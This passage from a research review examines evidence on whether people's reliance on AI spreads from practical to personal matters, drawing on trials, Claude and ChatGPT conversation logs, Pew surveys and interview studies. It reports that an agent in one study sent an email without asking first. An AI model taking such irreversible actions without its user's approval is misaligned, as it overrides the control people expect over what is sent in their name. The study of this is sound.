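Judging by the starting figures, which can be worked out from the numbers in each group, most of the gap seems to have a cause other than five minutes with AI making people want more of it.

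| Partner assigned | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

Most of the gap appeared because people who talked to a stranger became less inclined to choose AI. The before and after questions weren't identical, and every group had a conversation, so the changes are approximate. Still, the experiments support the claim that human contact draws people away from AI at least as well as they support the claim that AI draws people in. They also bear on the slippery slope's fourth premise, that the ability to stop declines, because they suggest that a preference for AI can weaken quickly when people talk to a person instead. This also means that someone who stops confiding in people would miss the experiences most likely to change her mind.

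Talking to an AI did change how supportive people thought it was. In these experiments and an earlier survey of 229 people, participants on average expected a human to be more emotionally supportive than an AI, but also more judgmental. Those who chose a human saw the human as much more supportive and about equally non-judgmental. After talking to an AI for five minutes, people who had wanted a human rated its support as highly as people who had wanted an AI had rated it at the start.

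This fits the earlier suggestion that people will drop limits they set only because AI isn't good enough yet. If Ruth keeps AI out of her friendships because she assumes it will give cold, useless replies, one good conversation with it could remove her reason for doing so.

People could become more open to another AI conversation without preferring the first one to a conversation with a human. Those who chose an AI and got one enjoyed the conversation more than people who talked to a human. Those who wanted a human but got an AI enjoyed it about as much as people who talked to a human, though they were somewhat more satisfied. So even if people were disappointed not to get a human, that wouldn't show that their preferences would stay the same.

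People in these experiments chose between AI and a stranger, which may make AI look more popular than it is. Someone who would rather tell a chatbot about her divorce than tell a stranger may still prefer to tell her brother. Across the survey and the two experiments, between 63 and 76 per cent of people initially chose AI over another participant. On the first day of the month-long trial, where "human" could mean a friend or a therapist, only 25.4 per cent were willing to choose AI for personal issues, while 82.1 per cent were willing to choose a human.

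The later experiment makes it less likely that these changes in belief depend on one old model. No comparable experiment exists for the month-long result, which comes from GPT-4o alone. A newer assistant might draw people in faster because it gives better support, or more slowly if its developer trained it to send people back to their friends.

### More willing, but not more dependent

People can become more willing to use AI without becoming dependent on it. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence in the same trial by asking participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.45 after one week and didn't rise significantly over the next three. The average for problematic use, which included trying and failing to cut down, was even lower, at 1.2, and didn't change either.

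Participants also spent little more time than they had to. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, which hardly changed over the four weeks. People paid to do a daily task may stop as soon as it is done, so their use at home could be different. But there was no sign that using AI for a few minutes a day led by itself to using it for much longer. Participants became more willing to talk to AI about personal issues, but did not report becoming more attached to it. This could be the start of relying on AI more than they would want, or a change of mind that they would be happy with on reflection.

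People who used ChatGPT for longer each day reported more dependence at the end, even after the researchers controlled for how dependent they were in the first week. Since people chose how long to use it beyond the required minimum, this doesn't show that longer use made them dependent. Something else, such as a bad month at work, could have caused both the longer use and the dependence.

Fang and colleagues also found that, among heavier users, non-personal conversations went with more dependence than open-ended ones did. If that is right, keeping AI to practical matters might stop reliance from spreading to other parts of life while encouraging deeper reliance in the practical ones. The researchers speculate that people who constantly seek advice and explanations may lose confidence in their own decisions. They also found that personal conversations went with slightly less dependence than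 open-ended ones, though many people would expect the opposite.

There are reasons to doubt both differences. In the analysis that tracks each participant week by week, dependence didn't differ significantly between topics. The table for the end-of-trial analysis lists 4,896 degrees of freedom for 981 people, which suggests the calculation counted each person five times and so overstated its precision. If this were corrected, neither difference would be statistically significant, although the link between longer use and dependence would remain.

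Another month-long trial suggests why people's preferences might shift more than the benefits justify. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, compared people who discussed emotional issues with an AI with people who discussed politics. The emotional group ended with slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations, mainly because the political group had improved while the emotional group had stayed the same. The researchers also varied how much the AI behaved as though it wanted a relationship. Relationship-seeking versions put people in a better mood during the conversations but had no lasting benefit for their wellbeing.

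A person who turns to AI to feel better tonight may succeed without feeling better over the month. If learning this would change her mind, and she had never decided to rely on AI so much, her growing reliance would count as drift. But the difference in emotional health was so small that many people could reasonably ignore it.

### Five days of relationship advice

A shorter trial at Google DeepMind shows how quickly people can grow closer to an AI. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The model kept no information about the first group, received summaries of its earlier conversations with the second, and had profiles of the third based on a long questionnaire. Far fewer people dropped out than in the ChatGPT trial, and 999 of the 1,107 who completed the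 first session completed all five.

Most of the changes appeared in all three groups, although the researchers had expected personalisation to matter. Closeness to the AI rose by about 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth; the average score was 4.2. Over time, people described their conversations as more intimate, revealed more about themselves, and became more inclined to take the AI's advice. By the researchers' count, personal disclosures rose fastest in the group whose model remembered earlier conversations. This looks like deepening within a single domain, although part of it may come from people getting used to the task.

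Participants also became more accepting of uses that nobody had assigned them. Their agreement that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot rose by 0.47 points, and their agreement that it is acceptable to share intimate information with one rose by 0.74. Agreement about seeking advice, which they had been doing, rose by only 0.17. This resembles Volokh's suggestion that a first step can change attitudes to later ones. But the questions were about what is acceptable for people in general, and someone can approve of chatbot friendships without wanting one.

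After the last session, the participants did an unrelated task in which an AI suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Akbulut and colleagues found that people with a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. A task like this could test whether relying on AI for relationships makes people less critical of it elsewhere, but only with a comparison group that hadn't spent the week taking advice from an AI.

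The trial also found signs of an effect on human relationships. After the five days, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. In the third group, whose model had a profile from the questionnaire, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to treat an assistant with a prepared profile as a replacement for a person because it seems more like a machine, while one that remembers earlier conversations seems more human. That might explain the drop in the group whose model had a memory, but comfort also fell in the group whose model remembered nothing.

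## What records of AI use show

Researchers paid people in the ChatGPT trial to talk to an AI, and chose the topics for many of them. Company logs, and chat histories that users donate for research, show what people ask when nobody has set them a task. These records can show whether anyone surrenders their judgement to AI in many parts of life at once. They are less useful for showing how people came to do so, because most of the records don't follow the same person over time.

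### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, published in January 2026 and included in that year's ICML machine-learning conference, comes closest to measuring whether people surrender their judgement to AI. The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 60 per cent of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An AI model filtered out purely technical exchanges, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for several kinds of risk. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because it counts the two as agreeing even when one chose "moderate" and the other "severe".

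Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, and they illustrate each with a version of the same example about a forest. In the first two versions, an AI misleads a person about the forest or shifts her values. In the third, she sees the forest accurately and wants to protect it, but she is short of time, so she asks the AI to write her public comment and submits something that doesn't express her view.

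The researchers usually couldn't tell what users really valued, so they rated each conversation for its *potential* to distort. On their account, a doctor also has this potential, because she controls a patient's treatment and much of what he knows about it, even if she never misuses her position. For value judgements and actions, the rating depended largely on how much the user had delegated. The researchers also rated signs that users depended on the AI or treated it as an authority over them. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

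| Rated for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorting value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorting actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The rates for actions are the most relevant to whether people can rely on AI in only some parts of life. A conversation counted as moderate if the user regularly delegated some isolated but significant decisions, and as severe if the user outsourced many decisions across domains. Moderate conversations were more than 50 times as common as severe ones.

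However, rating conversations one at a time makes delegation across domains look rarer than it is. Ruth might let an AI decide about her budget in one chat, her sleeping pills in another and a quarrel with a friend in a third. No single chat would show that she had delegated in more than one domain.

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5 per cent for health and wellness, 5 per cent for society and culture, and less than 1 per cent for software development. Anthropic's chart shows slightly higher figures for the first three topics, at about 9.5, 5.6 and 6.2 per cent, and about 1.2 per cent for business and finance.

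People who want to keep AI out of part of their lives would probably exclude it from their relationships before their spreadsheet work, so the rates are highest where they would most want to keep it out. But the figures cover only people who had already brought a relationship problem to Claude, so they omit anyone who has kept AI out of their marriage. Transcripts also rarely show whether a user had ever meant to keep it out.

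### Surrender in many domains at once

Some people hand over their judgement to AI in almost everything. Sharma and colleagues had a model group similar conversations and summarise each group without quoting anyone at length, to protect privacy. In one group, users called the AI "Master", "daddy" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it things like "you know better than me". According to the summary, they deferred to it on daily routines, personal relationships, money and physical safety.

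The rate of 1 in 3,900 for severe cases of this kind probably overstates how many people meant it. Some of the conversations were role play. In others the roles were reversed, with users demanding that the AI call *them* master. In 15 to 20 cases, the evidence included lines such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code.

The conversations that showed severe reliance are more convincing. These users consulted Claude about medical, legal, parenting, work and relationship questions over 40 to 300 or more exchanges. They asked questions like "should I shower or eat first" and worried about running out of messages, and some said they couldn't make decisions without it. About a quarter of the conversations rated moderate or severe for reliance involved people who had lost other support because family, friends or therapists were absent, estranged or rejected.

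This is close to total dependence, and it is rare. It appears in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, or about 600 in the whole sample, but the share of people who are dependent could be higher or lower. Suppose a dependent person has 100 conversations a week and everyone else has 5. If all 100 show the dependence, only about 1 person in 50,000 is dependent. If only one of the 100 shows it, about 1 in 500 is. Nobody can say which figure is closer without knowing which conversations belong to the same person.

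The records also don't show how these users became so reliant. Some may have started by asking about tax and gradually asked about more of their lives, including whether to shower. Others may have come to Claude during a breakdown, bereavement or divorce and asked about everything from the first day. Their reliance would not have spread from one part of life to another, so avoiding AI for their finances would not have protected them.

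### Approval now, regret later

The slippery-slope argument depends on each step looking acceptable when a person takes it. The high thumbs-up rates for risky conversations, described earlier, are consistent with this assumption. Anthropic also reports that approval fell below the baseline for all rated conversations when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's words, or adopted its values, against their own, but stayed high among users who had apparently adopted false beliefs.

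The drop is partly a result of the method, because Sharma and colleagues identified distorted actions mainly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who have just written "you made me do stupid things" are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because it suggests that people may still approve of a conversation that misled them. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, so nobody knows whether these users would have preferred an answer that left the decision to them.

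Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones, so the researchers could look for a trend in them. They classified more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of dependence and vulnerability also became more common.

The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole cause. Personal topics also became more common, but that doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those topics too.

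Sharma and colleagues give several other possible reasons and don't choose between them. People may have become more comfortable telling an AI about their troubles. Different people may have started using Claude or rating it. Better models may also have changed what people complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 are risky and 500 are complaints about code that doesn't work. If the next model writes better code and those complaints fall to 200, the total falls to 700 and the share of risky conversations rises from 5 per cent to about 7, although there are still 50 of them.

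### How a trend can appear when nobody changes

Any total that combines different people can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 100 people use an assistant in January, and 10 per cent of each person's conversations are personal. By December, newcomers have joined, and everyone has the same number of conversations. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Early users, December | Newcomers, December | Everyone, January | Everyone, December |
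|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes, 100 newcomers | 10% personal | 40% personal | 10% personal | 25% personal |
| Early users change, 200 newcomers | 30% personal | 0% personal | 10% personal | 10% personal |

In the first case, the company's figures would make it look as if AI was spreading into people's private lives, although no individual had changed how they used it. In the second, the figures would stay flat even though every early user had tripled the personal share of their conversations. This composition problem affects most published figures about AI use.

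OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use found that use outside work was growing even faster than use at work, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). This could mean that office workers had started asking about personal matters, such as their marriages, or that retired people and students had signed up.

Differences between groups of users can be larger than any change over time. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares OpenAI's global figures with Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. Self-expression made up 41 per cent of non-work conversations in the Australian sample and 11 per cent in OpenAI's figures. If a company's users came to resemble the WildChat group, its figures would show a large rise in personal use.

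Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't show whether using AI more changes how people use it, either. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, small talk was the main category that took up a larger share of conversations among heavier users, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), but those users may have been chattier from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that the most active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot did more professional and complex tasks than others. People who would later use Copilot on many days already used it differently in their first conversations, so experience can't be the main reason for the difference.

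Even one person's record can be misleading if it shows only the percentage of conversations on each topic. If Ruth has ten conversations a month with an AI assistant about spreadsheets and ten about her family, half of them are personal. If she starts using a specialised program for the spreadsheet work, all of her remaining conversations with the assistant are personal, although she confides in it no more than before.

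### Companionship that began with practical use

The clearest accounts of AI use spreading from practical matters to private ones come from people who ended up with an AI partner. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues of the top posts in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people in relationships with chatbots. Several users had started with practical tasks and developed a relationship with the AI without having looked for a companion.

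These accounts show that some people follow the path described in Shi and colleagues' essay, but not how many. Someone who has asked a chatbot for spreadsheet help for three years and never confided in it has no reason to post in a community for people with AI boyfriends. The posts may also leave out other events, such as a move to a new city, that would have made the person lonely regardless of how they used AI.

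Practical and personal matters often appear in the same conversation, which gives people an opportunity to move from one to the other. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a sample of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from two weeks in April 2025. The researchers sorted the emotional conversations into types such as coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic role play. In every type except sexual role play, most conversations also included personal advice.

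The people who checked the sorting found it hard to agree on a single topic for a conversation, because users combined several. A conversation about trouble at work could include how to handle a colleague, how to get promoted and whether the person was burning out. Ruth might bring such a problem to an assistant as a question about her job and end up discussing her health without having decided to. But the sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user for any type of conversation, so it can't show whether someone like her would come back the next week to talk about her health alone.

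### Following the same accounts

Three sets of records cover the same accounts long enough to look for changes in how a person uses AI. Hicke and Tomlinson used Microsoft's data. Karnam and colleagues asked people in the United States and Europe to donate their ChatGPT histories, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, did the same in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The table compares these records with the ones already described.

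| Records | AI | Period | Does the analysis follow the same accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, main sample | Claude | One week, December 2025 | No |
| Sharma and colleagues, rated conversations | Claude | Late 2024 to late 2025 | No |
| Anthropic, emotional conversations | Claude | Two weeks, April 2025 | No |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Bing Copilot | April to September 2024 | Yes, 11,905 users |
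| Karnam and colleagues | ChatGPT | January 2023 to October 2025 | Partly: 300 full histories, but monthly averages |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | ChatGPT | December 2022 to February 2026 | Yes, for 449 of 1,252 users |

Hicke and Tomlinson found that changes in how people used Copilot came mostly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. Across all users, simple factual questions fell from 62 to 49 per cent of conversations in six months, while requests to write text rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Individual users changed much less. Where the researchers did find change within users, such as in the complexity of their messages, the change across the whole population was about three times as large.

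The individual changes they did find included a shift from exploring to repeating what already worked. This is the opposite of what the slippery-slope argument predicts, since someone who settles into a few familiar uses isn't taking AI into new parts of her life. But six months is a short time for habits to spread, and in 2024 many people still used Copilot much like a search engine.

Karnam and colleagues found signs that participants' use of AI widened over a longer period. They scored each participant's range of topics on an index that rises when people cover more topics and divide their conversations more evenly among them. The average score rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, this is like going from just under three equally common topics to between five and six. Health's share of conversations was also a third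 larger with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, while programming's share was half as large.

Part of the increase could come from people talking to ChatGPT more. Someone who has three conversations in a month can't cover more than three topics, so the index tends to rise with use even if their interests stay the same. Each monthly average also covers whoever was active that month, so it can change when the mix of users changes. A GPT-4o model assigned the topics, and it agreed with human readers in only 70 per cent of the conversations they checked.

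The strongest evidence of change within individuals comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. They divided conversations into requests for information or advice, tasks for ChatGPT to do, and expressions of feelings or reflections. They compared each user's first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 15.3), and it rose for 81 per cent of users. The share of requests for information or advice fell by 10.6 points, and the share of tasks fell by 3.0.

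These results can be consistent with those for Copilot. A rise of 13.7 points over 20 months is about 4 points in six months, which could easily appear as a small change in a shorter study.

When a human reader checked a sample of the conversations that the software had labelled "expressive", only 35 per cent fit the label. Most of the others were questions or tasks in which the user had also revealed something personal. One of the researchers read 400 expressive conversations and found that nearly all contained a request. For instance, a Brazilian user asked for an explanation of a Bible verse, then described how illness was making it hard to prepare for a religious role. The increase is therefore better understood as people telling ChatGPT more about their lives than as people using it only for comfort.

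The increase also doesn't show that people were delegating more. The "doing" category, which covers tasks such as writing code or a CV, shrank. But if Ruth asks which treatment to have for her knee and books whatever the assistant recommends, the software would probably record that as asking. A growing habit of following advice without weighing it might therefore not show up in these figures.

The records also underrepresent people who have cut back on AI or quit. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited current ChatGPT users and compared only those with at least a year of history. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations. Anyone who tried ChatGPT for personal problems, disliked it and stopped using it would be missing. The average change among those who stayed therefore probably makes growth look more common than it is among everyone who starts.

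### Whether experience or the product changed people

If relying on AI in one domain leads people to rely on it in others, those who started earlier should rely on it in more domains. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared people who began using ChatGPT in 2022 or 2023 with people who began in 2024, over the eight quarters when both groups were active. The two groups' expressive shares rose and fell almost together and differed by only 2.7 points on average.

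If personal use grew mainly through each person's own experience, then at the average rate of increase, a person would have been about 8 points ahead of someone who started a year later. The actual gap was much smaller, which suggests that most of the rise came from something that affected old and new users at the same time. This estimate is rough because it assumes that people change at a steady rate.

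The most obvious possible cause is ChatGPT itself, which OpenAI changed several times in this period. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they can't separate what users learned from what newer models prompted them to reveal. Public attitudes may also have changed, since people were hearing from friends and the news that others confided in chatbots.

Karnam and colleagues found that, from mid-2024, the share of ChatGPT's messages that used human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30 to about 60 per cent, while users addressed it like a person roughly as often as before. ChatGPT also ended more of its answers with a question or an offer of further help. Before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, users took up at least one such suggestion in about 11 per cent of conversations that went beyond a single exchange, compared with almost half by the end of the study period.

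An assistant that offers further help could lead people to rely on AI in a new part of life even if their trust in it hasn't grown. Ruth might ask for help with her budget and learn that she can't afford to visit her mother this month. If the assistant offers to draft a message explaining this and she says yes, she has used AI for a family matter without ever deciding to bring it into that part of her life. If she later regretted how often this happened, it would be drift. Because developers choose whether an assistant makes such offers, an update could put pressure on limits she had kept for years.

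The same data also show people resisting ChatGPT's suggestions. Over the whole period, participants followed a suggestion in 18 per cent of exchanges and ignored a suggestion in 25 per cent. They followed at least one suggestion in 42 per cent of the conversations where they treated ChatGPT as a companion, but in only 25 per cent of those where they treated it as an adviser.

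## Surveys and interviews on where people draw the line

Records of AI use show what people asked a chatbot, but rarely what they had meant to keep from it, so researchers have to ask them. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, came close to asking this in June 2025, when it surveyed 5,023 US adults about what role AI should play in a range of activities.

In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report that 73 per cent of respondents said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. But 74 per cent wanted AI to have at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 66 per cent in developing new medicines. Views on government and mental health fell in between. In Pew Research Center's breakdown, 60 per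 cent wanted AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, while 46 per cent would give it at least a small role in mental health support.

If 66 per cent of Americans accept AI in drug development and 73 per cent reject it in advice about faith, at least 39 per cent must hold both views, because the two shares add up to 139 per cent. By the same arithmetic, at least 19 per cent accept AI for mental health support but reject it for advice about faith. A good many Americans therefore judge AI by what it would be doing.

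Some of these views differed a lot by education. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 85 per cent wanted AI to help develop medicines, compared with 52 per cent of those with a high school diploma or less. But most people at every level of education wanted AI kept out of judging who could fall in love. People can evidently favour AI in science without accepting it in private life.

Pew asked about AI's role in society, not about people's own plans, so these answers don't show which parts of their own lives people would keep AI out of. Someone can think that AI shouldn't advise people about God and still ask a chatbot to explain a psalm. The popular roles were also mostly jobs for experts. People in Ruth's position don't develop their own medicines, so we can't infer much from her approval of AI in a laboratory about whether she would let it choose her treatment.

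Kennedy and colleagues also asked more general questions about people's own lives. Nearly three-quarters of adults were willing to let AI help at least a little with everyday activities, but about six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Only 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had. Many people therefore seem to want limited help from AI, and many seem to feel that someone else is setting the limits.

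### What people use chatbots for

In February 2026, 42 per cent of US adults said they used chatbots to search for information, and 38 per cent of employed adults said they used them for work, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Personal uses were much rarer. In the full report, *Americans and AI 2026*, one in ten of the 5,119 adults surveyed said they used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer for companionship.

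Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 49 per cent of adults use chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. About one in five chatbot users therefore uses them for emotional support. The rest, about 39 per cent of all adults, use them only for other purposes.

Some of those people are probably keeping AI out of their emotional lives deliberately, but others may never have thought of confiding in a chatbot or had no troubles lately. The figure may also be too low if people underestimate their own use of AI, as the experiments by Yu and colleagues hint.

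In the 2025 survey, 58 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 40 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Adults under 30 are also the age group most likely to get emotional support from chatbots, and one in five does so, according to Pew Research Center. These figures do not show that individual young adults are inconsistent. Those who are worried and those who use chatbots for support could be entirely different people, since 58 and 20 per cent add up to less than 100.

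The limits Americans set on AI may not be typical, either. In *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note that people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed are less concerned about AI in daily life than Americans are. Lower concern doesn't necessarily mean fewer limits, though, since a person who is relaxed about AI may still keep it out of her prayers.

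### Trust in one system, task by task

In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science, to rate their trust in ChatGPT overall and for 11 tasks. The table shows how closely trust in ChatGPT for each task correlated with overall trust. A correlation of 1 would mean that the students ranked in the same order on both ratings, and 0 would mean that the ratings were unrelated.

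| Task | Average trust (1 to 5) | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | −0.04 |
| Explaining | 3.02 | 0.14 |
| Coding | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Editing | 2.94 | 0.06 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 0.23 |
| Writing | 2.79 | 0.16 |
| Translating | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Generating ideas | 2.73 | 0.00 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 | 0.13 |
| Finding sources | 2.19 | 0.31 |

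Only the correlations for finding sources, problem-solving and gathering information were statistically significant. With 11 tasks, one or two of these could be due to chance, and only the one for finding sources would stay significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. A student's overall trust in ChatGPT was therefore a poor predictor of whether they trusted it to summarise an article or write code. Single ratings are imprecise, which makes correlations look weaker than they are, but a strong link would probably still have shown up.

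The students' overall trust in ChatGPT averaged about 3.2, higher than their trust in it for any task in the table. The two scales had slightly different labels, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much they trust "AI" without specifying a task.

In interviews, four of the students explained some of their limits. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, trusted ChatGPT to find faults in code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug", but he wouldn't use it for anything important to his life. Ishaan, a postgraduate, had begun to trust it for gathering information, but then found that some of the references it gave him didn't exist. He kept using it to check grammar and summarise. Losing trust in it for one kind of task didn't end his trust in it for the others, as someone hoping for stable partial reliance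 would want.

However, students do all of these tasks for their courses or for fun, so a student could distinguish carefully between using ChatGPT for code and for citations without having considered whether to ask it about a break-up.

### Limits on actions

*Assistant or Actor?* suggests that people also draw lines based on what an AI does, whatever the subject. Its 20 participants, all computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, in a 45-minute session. The researchers chose five tasks that differed in privacy, how much a mistake would matter and whether it could be undone. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5.

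| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In their written comments, all 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought something should have stopped the agent until a person had read it. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this "delegation regret", meaning that the student accepts that the agent did the job well enough but wishes it hadn't acted without permission.

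The researchers identified this regret from comments and didn't measure its strength. They had also asked what was most confusing or risky about each task, which invites complaints. The agent did worst on the email task, so the email's quality may account for some of the lost trust. The researchers suspect that the students were most bothered by an action they couldn't undo and that another person would see. They acknowledge that they can't separate those two causes.

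The students' regret shows that people may discover a limit only by crossing it. A survey beforehand would have missed this limit or recorded it misleadingly. After the session, the students strongly agreed that they preferred to approve important actions (average 4.60). Yet they had been least concerned about approval for the assignment check, where a mistake could have hurt their grade. The agent only had to identify the right file, and the students could look at it before submitting anything. They seem to have used "important" to mean something closer to "hard to take back".

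Ruth could apply a limit like this in every domain. She might let an agent compare care homes for her father and draft a letter to her sister, but send the letter herself. This limit would be easier to keep than one based on subject, because software can require her approval before it sends a message, while she would have to notice for herself that a question about money had become one about family.

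It would do little to keep AI out of a part of life that people want to reserve for themselves, though. The students trusted the agent most when it recommended an internship, a choice that depends heavily on what a person wants from life. The recommendation didn't worry them because they could ignore it. But advice people can ignore is also the most likely way for AI to influence how someone votes or whether she forgives a friend.

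### Whether the limits move

A single survey can't show whether people keep to their limits. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months. Nearly everyone used ChatGPT, and the share using AI daily rose from 52.4 to 95.7 per cent. The table shows the percentage who used AI for each purpose.

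| Purpose | First wave (21 people) | Second wave (36) | Third wave (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 52.4 | 72.2 | 82.6 |
| Checking correctness | 52.4 | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| Regular work | 19.0 | 50.0 | 65.2 |
| Programming | 28.6 | 52.8 | 34.8 |
| Generating ideas | 66.7 | 61.1 | 47.8 |
| Wording text | 66.7 | 61.1 | 43.5 |

Hümmer and colleagues think participants tried AI for many things and then kept it for the uses where it helped most. If so, people can use AI far more often and still go back to doing some of the thinking and writing they had given it.

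But some participants left and others joined between the three waves, and the researchers compared only the percentages for each wave. Students made up 43 per cent of the first wave and 61 per cent of the third, so the changes could reflect who answered. The samples were also small. Fourteen of 21 people used AI to generate ideas in the first wave and 11 of 23 in the third, a difference that could easily be chance, as could the fall in using it to word text. The rise in research use is less likely to be chance, but a change in who took part could still explain it.

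The share who regarded using AI in an academic thesis as cheating fell from 66.7 to 38.9 per cent and then rose to 69.6, but the same problem affects this result. People may have relaxed a rule, seen where it led and restored it, or the second group may have been more lenient than the other two.

*I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that questioned 16 creators of digital comics before and after they handed work to AI, but within one session. The researchers watched them use ChatGPT 3.5 to develop a story and design a character, and the image generator Midjourney to draw it. At each stage, more than half of the creators accepted the AI's output with slight changes or none. The researchers then asked the creators how much they would like to delegate in future.

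Sixteen authors each gave three answers about how much they wanted to delegate to AI in future. Of the 48 answers, 23 were for delegating less than the author had just done, 20 were for delegating the same amount and 5 were for delegating more. If the slippery-slope argument were right, we would expect the authors to want to delegate more. In nine cases, an author who had accepted the AI's work almost unchanged wanted in future to use it only to evaluate their own ideas, or not at all.

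Their reasons suggest that some of this caution would not last. Thirteen authors complained about how hard it was to get the AI to produce what they had in mind, and ten said its ideas were unoriginal. ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model when the paper appeared, and better systems could resolve both complaints. Ten also disliked losing control of their own work. One called the process convenient "but also uncomfortable", because she hadn't used her creativity at all. A better AI might strengthen that objection. However, the authors were only stating their intentions, and nobody checked what they did later.

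### The same people a year later

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) builds on a five-week experiment with 149 US adults in the summer of 2024. Eighty-nine had to spend at least ten minutes a day on social and emotional conversations with ChatGPT Plus, Copilot Pro, Gemini Advanced or Pi, and the other 60 used AI as they normally would. In August 2025, 114 of the 149 answered another survey.

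By then, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups in dependence on AI, problematic use, loneliness or wanting AI for company or escape. The shift in preferences during the 28-day ChatGPT trial might likewise fade once people are no longer paid to have the conversations. But with so few people, Suh and colleagues could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about half a standard deviation. People in the comparison group were also free to confide in AI whenever they liked.

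The researchers mainly wanted to know who would develop problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. They measured it in 2025 with ten statements, scored from 1 to 5. It was uncommon, with an average score of 1.62 and only seven people above the midpoint. In August 2024, the same people had rated four kinds of reason for using AI: practical benefit, entertainment, company and escape.

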